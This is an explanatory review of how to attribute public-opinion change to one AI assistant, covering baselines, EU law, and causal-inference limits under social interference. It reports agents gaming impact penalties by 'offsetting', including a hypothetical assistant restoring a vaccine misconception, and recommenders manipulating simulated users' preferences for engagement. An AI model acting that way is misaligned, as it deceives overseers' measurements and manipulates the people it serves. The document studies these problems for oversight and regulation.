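# Counterfactual baselines for attributing public opinion change to one AI assistant

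## What it means to attribute a change in public opinion to one assistant

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and drafts, edits or summarises text in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. An assistant is deployed once the public can use it, either as a standalone product or as a feature of another one, such as a button that rewrites a social media post. Attributing a change in public opinion to an assistant means saying how much of the change would not have happened without it. This requires comparing the opinions people hold, which pollsters can measure, with the opinions they would have held if the assistant had been absent or different. Those hypothetical opinions are the baseline, which researchers can only estimate.

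### How an assistant reaches opinions

The most obvious way an assistant can change public opinion is through conversation. When someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the answer includes only some of the relevant facts, in a particular order. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments found such conversations can persuade people on political questions, then turns to two routes that have received less attention.

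One of these is editing, where a user drafts a post, an assistant polishes it, and other people read the polished version. LinkedIn offered such a feature for more than two years before withdrawing it. To see whether polishing changes the opinion in a text, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to polish human-written texts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They used a set of automatic text classifiers to score each original and each rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On a collection of Twitter posts covering six topics, Google's gemma-3-12b-it shifted the average score towards "in favour" on five, including feminism and abortion, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though a few shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

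The other route is summarizing and explaining what people read. YouTube generates summaries of videos, and X has an "Explain this post" button that calls Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt this feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, which produced 1,170 explanatory claims. A second language model sorted the claims by stance. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. They then removed X's four guidelines to the model one at a time. A single guideline, which tells Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, accounted for most of the difference, and without it the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The audit is narrow because the posts date from 2016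 and concern one topic.

Both tests measured texts, not whether reading them changed what anyone thought. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest a large user study on a live platform to answer that question.

### The constraint as a formula

Suppose a regulator, or the developer, wants to cap this kind of influence. A collective-effect constraint is a requirement that an AI system must not move a stated measure of a population's opinions by more than a stated amount. Write $x^{A}$ for the list of everyone's opinions with the assistant in use and $x^{B}$ for the same list in the baseline. Let $S$ be a summary of such a list, $d$ a distance between two summaries, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. The constraint is

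$$d\big(S(x^{A}),\,S(x^{B})\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

If $S$ is a single number, such as the average, $d$ is the absolute difference. $S$ can also be the whole distribution of opinions, in which case $d$ has to be a distance between distributions.

The choice of $S$ can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, five people hold opinions between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as in favour, and spread is the average distance from the mean. The example compares two imaginary assistants, P and Q, against the same baseline.

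| World | The five opinions | Average | Share in favour | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.24 |
| With P | 0.30, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.08 |
| With Q | 0.16, 0.46, 0.46, 0.76, 0.96 | 0.56 | 40% | 0.24 |

With a limit of 0.05 (five percentage points for the share), P complies with a rule about the average but badly violates a rule about either the share in favour or the spread. It has changed all five people's minds and would turn a lost referendum into a won one, yet the average has not moved. Q violates a rule about the average but complies with the other two. Someone drafting the rule with elections in mind would probably pick the share in favour, and someone worried that everybody will come to think alike would pick the spread. Tsirtsis and colleagues work mostly with the average.

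### Two worlds, one of them observed

The formula compares two worlds, only one of which occurs. Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes, where each potential outcome is the opinion a person would hold under one arrangement of who has the assistant. For $N$ people, an arrangement is a list $z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$, where $z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ has the assistant and 0 if not. Person $i$'s opinion under that arrangement is $Y_i(z)$. Ten people have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible arrangements, so each person has 1,024 potential outcomes, and a researcher sees only one of them at any one time.

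Counterfactuals are easier to test in software than in public opinion. In the audit of X's button, the researchers could send Grok the same post with and without a guideline and compare the answers. No one can observe the same person or country over the same year both with and without an assistant.

It is tempting to use opinions from before the assistant's release as the missing half. But opinions change for other reasons too. Say support for a policy stood at 50% before the release and 56% a year later. If support would otherwise have stayed at 50%, the assistant added six points. If a recession would have carried it to 58% anyway, the assistant took two points away. The same pair of polls fits both stories. (There is also some freedom in what "without it" means: no AI assistants at all, this one withdrawn while its rivals stay, or a version of it that does not lean.)

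A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix it to a single value. Suppose a survey finds that users of an assistant favor nuclear power more than non-users do. The assistant may have persuaded them, or people who already favored nuclear power may have been more likely to sign up. Surveying a hundred million people would not rule out either explanation, so the effect is not identifiable from that survey alone. If a coin toss decided who got the assistant, and we assume that people do not influence one another, the average effect would be identifiable. A larger sample would only make the estimate more precise.

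### When people influence one another

In any real public, some people's opinions depend on whether other people use the assistant. This is called interference, and it makes that last assumption false. For example, Ana never uses the assistant, but her view of rent control shifts after her brother Ben repeats an argument he got from it.

With interference, "the effect of the assistant" can mean several different quantities. Suppose Ana and Ben are the whole population, and their opinions under each arrangement would be as follows (the numbers are again invented).

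| Who has the assistant | Ana's opinion | Ben's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben only | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ana only | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The direct effect is the change in a person's opinion due to that person's own use, with everyone else's use held fixed. For Ben, while Ana goes without, it is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Spillover is the change in a person's opinion due to other people's use. Ana, who has no assistant, moves from 0.40 to 0.46 when Ben gets one, a spillover of 0.06. The global effect is average opinion if everyone had the assistant minus average opinion if nobody had it:

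$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,Y_i(1,\dots,1)-Y_i(0,\dots,0)\,\big].$$

Here it is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16, the direct effect and the spillover added together.

A researcher who gives only Ben the assistant and then compares the two siblings gets 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04, a quarter of the global effect. Her measurements are correct, but Ana is a poor stand-in for the world without the assistant because some of its influence has already reached her through Ben. If Ana tended to react against her brother instead, the same comparison would give too large an estimate.

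The global effect matches the constraint only when the summary is the average, everyone actually has the assistant, and nobody has it in the baseline. In practice only some people use an assistant, and a rule has to compare that actual arrangement with the baseline.

### Why the estimate is hard

It is hard to put a usable number on one assistant's effect on public opinion. Users influence each other, so comparing users with non-users can miss much of the effect. Small leanings may also build up as posts circulate, which happens in a mathematical model of a social network by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

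Newspapers, campaigns, events and rival assistants also influence opinion at the same time. The effects of rival assistants are hard to separate because the assistants seem to lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families and suspect that overlapping training data from the internet explains them. If assistants do share biases, the direction in which opinion moves does little to show which assistant moved it.

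A group with no exposure to any assistant would make a natural baseline, but such a group is hard to find because nearly everyone is exposed. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the European Union, and they describe these as only part of ChatGPT's user base there. That is about a third of the EU's population. People who use no assistant still read posts that one has edited and talk to friends who have consulted one.

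### Who needs the number

Companies that run very large online services in the EU have a legal reason to want such an estimate, as do the officials, auditors and researchers who check on them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In the legislators' final text from the Council of the EU, Article 34 requires their providers to assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Providers must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify.

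Saying that an effect stems from a service is a causal claim, which requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Article 34 specifies no baseline, measure of opinion, or numerical limit. It also concerns only negative effects, whereas a collective-effect constraint would cap movement in any direction. The nearest thing to a method is in the European Commission's guidance on election risks. *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommends that providers measure how well their countermeasures work, for instance through A/B testing, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature and compares the results. Such a test compares two designs among the users of one service, and interference arises as soon as those users talk to each other.

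These duties now extend to an assistant. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this is a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. How far the obligations reach beyond web search into ordinary chat is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover. They also note that the designation will let vetted outside researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. That access may matter more for estimating a baseline than the company's own assessment.

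The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the companies that supply the underlying models. Tsirtsis and colleagues wrongly describe the act as not yet in force. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its rules for general-purpose models already apply. Under *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models and assess and mitigate the risks. The act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives more detailed requirements for companies that sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the code requires providers to assess in every case. Signatories also have to report serious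 incidents, and their reports should set out the chain of events that led to the harm and the model's part in it. That format suits an accident that happened on a particular date, but a drift of a few points in average opinion over two years would be hard to fit into it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that either law covers a model that only tilts what its users write. One reason they give is that a tilted post need not be illegal, false or misleading. That seems open to dispute, since "civic discourse" and "society as a whole" are broad terms and neither side cites a court decision. Their other reason, that nobody has yet shown that such tilts change public debate or voting, is harder to answer.

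## Which comparison world to choose

"Without the assistant" can describe several worlds, and the choice among them can determine whether an assistant breaks a rule. Suppose 50% of a country supported a policy when an assistant launched, and 58% support it now. Suppose also that a perfect simulator could compute what support would be today in three hypothetical worlds. In the no-AI baseline, no AI assistant exists. In the removal baseline, this assistant is missing and its rivals remain. In the neutral-version baseline, people use the assistant as much as they do now, but it favors neither side of the issue.

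| Baseline | Support in that world | Effect (58 minus baseline) | What counts as the assistant's doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions at launch | 50% | 8 points | Every change since launch, whatever caused it |
| No-AI | 53% | 5 points | The joint effect of all AI assistants |
| Removal | 57% | 1 point | What this assistant adds to what its users would have found elsewhere |
| Neutral-version | 55% | 3 points | The lean in its answers |

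If the limit is two points, the assistant complies under the removal baseline and exceeds it under the other three. The four effects are compatible. In this example, events and news coverage alone would have raised support from 50% to 53%. Rival assistants, together with a neutral version of this one, would have raised it to 55%, and this assistant's lean accounts for the last three points. Removing the assistant makes little difference because most of its users would switch to rivals that lean the same way. This is a problem for a regulator because several assistants that lean alike could each pass a removal test while together moving the public by five points.

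Only the launch figure comes from a poll, and the others are estimates. Most existing proposals for making these estimates come from research on recommender systems, which pick the items in a feed, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

### Opinions at launch and forecasts from them

A software agent can damage its surroundings while it carries out a task, for instance by breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

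$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A collective-effect constraint also measures distance from a baseline, but it caps that distance instead of penalizing it.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the dish away, because the person eating the sushi would have changed the world permanently.

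Using opinions at launch as the baseline has the same defect. Suppose a corruption scandal turns the public against a minister. This baseline would attribute the change to the assistant. Training the assistant to keep opinions close to where they were at launch would then reward it for talking people out of their reaction to the scandal, which is the kind of influence the rule was meant to limit.

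Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, distinguish three kinds of baseline. One is a fixed state, which here means public opinion at the start. They regard it as a heuristic for cases where one can record the starting state and expects little change. Opinion on a settled question might change little over a few weeks, but it is unlikely to stay that stable over the years an assistant is in use.

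Their state baseline replaces the frozen value with a rule for how the state tends to evolve. For public opinion, the rule could be a trend line through old polls. The choice of polls affects which changes the forecaster attributes to the assistant. A trend from years when nobody had an AI assistant approximates the no-AI baseline, while a trend from the year before this assistant's launch, when people already used its rivals, is closer to the removal baseline. In both cases, the forecaster attributes to the assistant the effect of any event that the trend did not predict.

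### A world in which the system did nothing

Comparing the agent's world with one where the agent does nothing solves the sushi problem, because the person eats the sushi in both. Doing nothing can mean that the agent was never turned on, a definition that Krakovna and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, it means that the agent takes a null action at every step.

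This baseline has a different fault. In another grid world, a vase moves towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so several of the penalties led the agent to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to avoid being penalised for the difference. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

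An assistant could have a reason to do the same with beliefs. Suppose its accurate answers have corrected a common mistake about a vaccine. The mistake would persist in a world without the assistant, so the correction counts as a deviation every day, and the assistant could shrink that deviation by restoring the mistake. A cap gives no such incentive until the assistant nears the limit. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that offsetting is not always bad. If the assistant had spread the mistake itself, we would want it to undo the damage.

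Krakovna and colleagues use stepwise inaction to avoid offsetting. At each step they compare the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The rescued vase is safe in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase will break some steps later, and by then the broken vase is part of the baseline. This can be fixed by running both worlds forward with no further action and comparing what happens.

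Delayed effects are normal in public opinion because people repeat arguments weeks after hearing them. Small effects also add up. An assistant that moved support by 0.01 points a day would stay under almost any daily cap but move support by 3.65 points in a year.

The two kinds of inaction correspond to two meanings of removing the assistant. The 57% in the table is what support would be today if the developer had never released it. A regulator considering a ban needs to know what would happen if the developer withdrew it tomorrow. Support would then start from 58%, and it might take years to fall to 57% or might never fall that far. Evidence about the assistant's past effect is not enough to determine how much of that effect a ban would reverse.

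### The same users under another policy

Farquhar and colleagues consider a third option, the policy baseline, which is the most principled of the three. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, such as which article to show or how to answer a question. The designer picks a policy that seems trustworthy and works out how users would have developed under it. The neutral-version baseline is a policy baseline that uses the neutral assistant as the policy.

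They are concerned with "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a goal for, such as political beliefs. During training, they calculate the system's reward as if users' preferences had followed the baseline, so the system gains nothing by changing them. They acknowledge that the system may still change those preferences systematically as a side effect. A collective-effect constraint has a different purpose, and its cap on opinion change would apply to that side effect too.

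In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, so a system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed.

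Farquhar and colleagues also ran into an identifiability problem. They maximise the effect of the system's actions on its reward, excluding any effect that passes through users' preferences. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify that effect without further assumptions. Comparing total opinion change under two policies avoids this problem, but it would probably arise for a rule that allowed an assistant to change minds by informing people and forbade it to do so by slanted wording.

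### Estimating a "natural" baseline from user data

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate a policy baseline from the kind of data companies already hold. Ideally, they would compare a recommender with a world in which each user could see and weigh all the available content. No such users exist, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random. They called the changes that follow "natural preference shifts".

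Their method starts from logs of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. A neural network reads part of a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. A formula called the choice model then uses those preferences to predict what the user will pick from the next set of items. They train the network until the predictions fit the logged choices. To forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed, they let it select items, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs gives a forecast for the whole group of users.

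They then need a distance between the forecast and the baseline. If $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item a user picks at time $t$ under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ the user's preferences under $\pi$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the same user would have had in the baseline, the distance is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The product $x^{\top}u$ is the value a user with preferences $u$ gets from item $x$, so $D$ is large when people come to enjoy things they would not have enjoyed in the baseline world.

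Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. The users started near 130°. With random recommendations, most of them drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove them towards 270°, where the simulated users choose more predictably and therefore engage more. Penalising the recommender for distance from both the random baseline and the users' initial preferences lowered total engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, but kept preferences much closer to the baseline.

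Someone who wants to enforce a numerical limit needs accurate estimates more than a successful penalty. Subtracting the engagement totals that Carroll and colleagues report gives the distance from the random baseline, under both the simulated users' true behaviour and the learned model.

| Recommender | Distance using true behaviour | Distance using the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a penalty | 8.58 | 3.53 |
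| Trained with a penalty | 0.71 | 1.54 |

Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the learned model ranks the two recommenders correctly. But it estimates less than half the true distance for the more manipulative one and more than double the true distance for the other. If a rule set the limit at 5, the unpenalised recommender's estimated distance would be within the limit, while its true distance would be far above it. On this evidence, the method can help a designer choose between two systems but is not yet accurate enough to enforce a limit.

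The task would be harder outside the simulation. Carroll and colleagues had to assume they knew the choice model, and they caution that real people have more complicated preferences, which depend on beliefs about the world. They also chose a setting in which they knew manipulation would benefit the recommender. Different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, so even unlimited logs might not identify what people want, although this caused no trouble in their tests. In half of their simulated histories, the recommender had shown the random baseline selection 80% of the time. The network therefore had plenty of training data from conditions close to the ones it had to predict, and few companies would have such logs.

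Earlier systems may also have changed users before the logs begin, and a forecast from today's preferences would treat that change as part of the starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which infers a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and replays the history under a different recommender, though its predictions were somewhat worse. Neither procedure includes spillover between users, because both simulate each user separately.

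The random recommender also has no obvious equivalent for an assistant, because a random reply to a question is useless in a way that a feed of random posts is not. The closest option is to change only one feature of the assistant, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they ran Grok without the guideline about mainstream narratives. The changed version may lean in other ways, but comparing the two versions isolates the effect of one design decision on the text people receive.

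### An unfiltered feed

An auditor of a social media platform can often produce a baseline on demand. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes comparing the feed a platform selects for a user with what the user would see without filtering. On Twitter, the unfiltered feed could be posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. The paper's default baseline draws at random from content the user has agreed to see, such as friends' posts, and leaves out advertisements and suggested posts.

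One test compares the same user in two hypothetical worlds that differ only in the feed. In both, the user then faces the same decisions, including which candidate to vote for. The platform passes if nobody could confidently tell from those decisions which world had the filtered feed.

The auditor does not observe any decisions. She submits invented user profiles, obtains both feeds for each profile, and fits the same type of statistical model to both, which gives two sets of parameters, $\hat\theta'$ and $\hat\theta''$. The platform fails if, for any profile,

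$$(\hat\theta'-\hat\theta'')^{\top} I(\hat\theta')\,(\hat\theta'-\hat\theta'')>\frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\alpha),$$

or if the same inequality holds with $I(\hat\theta'')$. Here $m$ is the number of items in a feed, $r$ is the number of parameters, and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate for one profile. The chi-squared value on the right marks the size of difference that chance alone would exceed with probability $\alpha$. The matrix $I$, known as the Fisher information, is larger when the items in a feed resemble one another, which makes a given difference easier to detect. The auditor needs to run the two algorithms but does not need to see their code, so the platform can keep its trade secrets.

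In one of their simulations, Cen and colleagues describe each item by a single number, give the baseline feed an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and use feeds of 30 items with $\alpha=0.01$. The threshold is then about 0.61. If both feeds have a variance of 1, their averages must differ by about 0.78 before the platform fails. A lean of 0.2 in every user's feed would usually pass because the audit examines each profile separately, even though a collective-effect constraint is supposed to catch small leans that reach millions of people.

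Adding up the differences across users would make such a lean easier to detect. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, do this over a period of time, but for a different reason. They object that Cen and colleagues in effect build the test around the most gullible user imaginable, so it raises an alarm as soon as that user's opinion shifts slightly and leaves everyone else no room to change their minds gradually. However, averaging can hide a large shift in a small group.

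All these audits compare content. It is reasonable to expect similar decisions if two feeds are similar enough, but a difference between feeds does not show how many points public opinion moved, so an auditor could not use these audits to fill in the table at the start of this section.

Some uses of an assistant have an equivalent of the unfiltered feed. When an assistant polishes a post, its version can be compared with the user's own draft, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did to measure the tilt in their rewriting tests. When it summarises a video, the summary can be compared with the video. But when someone asks an open question, there is no earlier text to compare with the answer.

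*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposes comparing a system's outputs for two different inputs, so an auditor can do without a baseline feed. The rules require an algorithm to behave similarly for specified pairs of users. For example, left-leaning and right-leaning users should receive similar medical articles about COVID-19. Applied to an assistant, this test would reveal unequal treatment, but it would miss a slanted answer that was the same for everyone.

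### Whether "natural" change is neutral

Huleihel and Refael describe their comparison feed as "natural/fair" because its selection ignores the platform's financial interests. Carroll and colleagues also use the word "natural". Both descriptions are open to objection, because newspapers, campaigns and other companies' models influence what people think even when one assistant is absent. In the invented example, the removal baseline of 57% includes rival assistants' effect on opinion, and the no-AI baseline of 53% includes the influence of the press. It is unclear why opinion formed under those influences should be the standard for judging another.

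The research gives this objection some support. Random recommendations changed preferences in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, so a random policy is an influence too. Cen and colleagues concede that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them, and a platform that shows them will pass. Using inaction as the baseline is no safer. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage by comparison.

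The objection defeats the claim that baseline opinions are the ones people ought to hold, but Carroll and colleagues do not claim this. They propose investigating when a recommender's effect differs greatly from a shift they consider safe. They expect false alarms because their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so some harmless systems will be flagged. A baseline used to trigger an investigation only needs to be stable and chosen in advance. The investigator can then judge the assistant on other grounds, such as whether its answers were accurate or left out relevant evidence.

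This reply is convincing as a case for triggering an investigation, but it would not justify a fine. Fining an assistant for straying too far from the baseline assumes that it should have stayed close, and in the vaccine example it should not have. A tripwire can also fail to go off when it should. If a disinformation campaign would have raised support to 58% in every comparison world, an assistant that repeated the campaign's claims might show no effect.

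### Matching the baseline to the question

Measuring the harm AI assistants have done to public debate requires the no-AI baseline, which gives five points in the example. Those five points are the combined effect of all the assistants. Attributing all five to each of three companies would add up to fifteen points when opinion moved only five, so a further step has to divide the five points among the companies.

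The removal baseline is suited to deciding whether to withdraw the assistant. If a ban would send most users to similar assistants, it would achieve little, and a small removal effect correctly reflects that. But the removal effect is a poor measure of the developer's conduct, because it shrinks when rivals behave just as badly.

The neutral-version baseline is the best one for attributing opinion change to a fault in the assistant's design. Under this baseline, the developer is not responsible for news events or what rivals do, but is still responsible for a lean that rivals share. The developer can also act on the result by changing the model. However, somebody must define what it means not to lean. On a disputed question of fact, an assistant could give each side equal space or weight each side by the evidence, and these two versions would produce different baselines.

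Article 34 of the Digital Services Act refers to the "design, functioning or use" of a service but names no baseline. "Design" suggests a comparison with a differently built version, while "use" could suggest a comparison with a world where people do not use the service at all. In the example, the first reading gives three points, and the second gives one or five, depending on whether the rivals remain in that world.

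## What theory says can be known when users influence each other

Suppose a regulator has chosen a baseline. It may still be impossible to learn what opinion would be in that world, even with perfect polls and a randomised experiment. To see why, take a country where opinion on some policy runs from 0 to 100, and suppose each person's opinion follows the rule

$$Y_i = a + d\,z_i + s\,\bar z .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ uses the assistant and 0 if not, and $\bar z$ is the share of the population that uses it. The number $a$ is average opinion if nobody uses it, $d$ is the direct effect, and $s$ is the spillover onto each person when everyone else uses it. Half the population, chosen by coin toss, gets the assistant, and pollsters then survey everybody without error. The table shows two countries where this could happen.

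| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $d$, $s$ | 40, 2, 6 | 43, 2, 0 |
| Average among non-users | 43 | 43 |
| Average among users | 45 | 45 |
| Average if nobody used it | 40 | 43 |
| Average if everybody used it | 48 | 45 |
| Global effect | 8 | 2 |

The surveys are the same in both countries, but the global effect is four times larger in the first. A rule that compares actual opinion with opinion in a world where nobody has the assistant has the same problem. Actual opinion averages 44, so the assistant has added four points in the first country and one in the second. If the limit is two points, only the first country's assistant breaks the rule.

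Surveying more people would not help, because everyone lives in a country where half the population uses the assistant. The spillover adds $s/2$ to every opinion, just as a higher $a$ would, so any values of $a$ and $s$ with $a+s/2=43$ fit the data. The coin toss does reveal the direct effect, which is 2 in both countries.

### Why the missing arrangements stay missing

The example assumes a very simple rule for how people influence each other. In *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, Basse and Airoldi (2017) ask what an experiment can reveal without such a rule, when each person's outcome may depend in any way on which treatments other people get. They treat the potential outcomes as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness comes from assigning the treatments. The two treatments can be any pair, such as the current assistant and a neutral version of it, so the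 results are not limited to one baseline.

An estimator is a formula that turns the data into an estimate. It is unbiased if its average over all the assignments the experiment might produce equals the true value, whatever the potential outcomes are. Basse and Airoldi prove in their first theorem that, under arbitrary interference, no unbiased estimator of the global effect exists for an experiment that always treats some participants but never all of them.

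The proof needs only Ana and Ben from the opening section. Suppose an experimenter tosses one coin to decide which of them gets the assistant. She will see either the "Ben only" row of their table or the "Ana only" row. In the original table, both siblings hold an opinion of 0.56 when both have the assistant, and the global effect is 0.16. If that 0.56 were 0.90 instead, the global effect would be 0.50. Nothing the experimenter could observe would change, so any formula she uses would give the same average answer in both cases, and that answer cannot equal both 0.16 and 0.50. When interference is unrestricted, opinions under one arrangement place no limit on opinions under another.

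An exception is an experiment that has some chance of treating everyone and some chance of treating no one. Suppose the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each sibling, so all four arrangements are equally likely. Basse and Airoldi show the form an unbiased estimator must then take. The simplest version multiplies the average opinion by four if both siblings have the assistant, multiplies it by minus four if neither does, and returns zero otherwise. The four possible estimates are 2.24, −1.60, 0 and 0. They average 0.16, the correct value, but none is close to it. With ten people, the multiplier is 1,024, and the estimate is zero in 1,022 of the 1,024 arrangements.

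Statisticians often accept a little bias if the estimate is accurate overall, so Basse and Airoldi also look at mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth. If every outcome lies between 0 and $M$, then for any estimator and any number of people there are potential outcomes for which

$$\text{mean squared error}\;\ge\;\frac{M^2}{8}.$$

This second theorem covers experiments that treat a fixed number of randomly chosen people and experiments that assign each person by coin toss. With arbitrary interference, the bound corresponds to a typical error of about 35 points on a 100-point scale, whether the experiment includes ten people or a million. Without interference, the paper's formulas imply a typical error of at most 0.2 points when a million people are split into two equal groups.

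### The reflection problem

Most data on assistants come from people who chose whether to use one. In such data, members of a group often hold similar opinions. They may be copying the group, or the group average may only summarise opinions they formed separately. Manski (1993) calls the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. He explains the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006). Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and their reflection move together any number of times without learning which one causes the other to move.

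The working paper behind the article, Manski (1991), gives the algebra. Suppose a person's opinion depends on the average opinion $\bar y$ in their group and on their own use of the assistant:

$$y_i = c + \beta\,\bar y + \gamma z_i + u_i ,$$

where $\beta$ is the pull of the group and $u_i$ covers everything else, which is assumed to be unrelated to the group or to use. Averaging over the group and solving for $\bar y$ gives

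$$\bar y = \frac{c+\gamma\bar z}{1-\beta}.$$

Both countries in the table are cases of this model with $\gamma=2$. In the first, $c=10$ and $\beta=0.75$, so people conform strongly. In the second, $c=43$ and $\beta=0$, so they do not conform at all.

If the share of users is the same in every group, every group has the same average opinion, and the data contain no information about $\beta$. The global effect is $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, so it is unknown too.

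If everyone uses the assistant in some towns and nobody does in others, and the two kinds of town differ by eight points, the data fit both strong conformity with $\gamma=2$ and no conformity with $\gamma=8$. Manski counts this as another failure of identification, because the data cannot separate persuasion from conformity. But the global effect is eight points in both cases, which is enough for a collective-effect constraint, since it concerns total movement regardless of how much came from the assistant and how much from the neighbours. In the working paper *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, Manski (2010) also emphasises that identifying potential outcomes is a different problem from identifying the equations that produce them.

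The model's parameters can be identifiable when the share of users varies between groups and most groups contain both users and non-users. But the researcher must already know which groups influence people, which might be their town, their workplace or the accounts they follow, because she can't infer this from the data. For any grouping she tries, the average opinion of a group's members equals the group average by definition, so a model in which everyone mirrors the group can always be made to fit. Manski warns that a researcher could mistake this fit for evidence of influence. He adds that studies rarely justify their choice of groups or check that people know what their group thinks.

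Data over time can help, because this month's opinions cannot have caused last month's. But the researcher has to know how long influence takes. Manski found that some studies assumed people respond to their contemporaries, while others assumed a lag of a few years or a generation, usually without evidence. An argument that someone picks up from an assistant might reach a friend the same evening or months later.

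### Friends who were already alike

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, makes it hard to measure influence even with a map of actual friendships, which seems more informative than a crude division into groups. A researcher could use the map to check whether people's opinions change after their friends start using an assistant, but people who resemble their friends might have changed their opinions anyway. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, because they became friends through a shared love of danger, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is about to collapse. Holding Joey back would stop Ian only in the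 first case.

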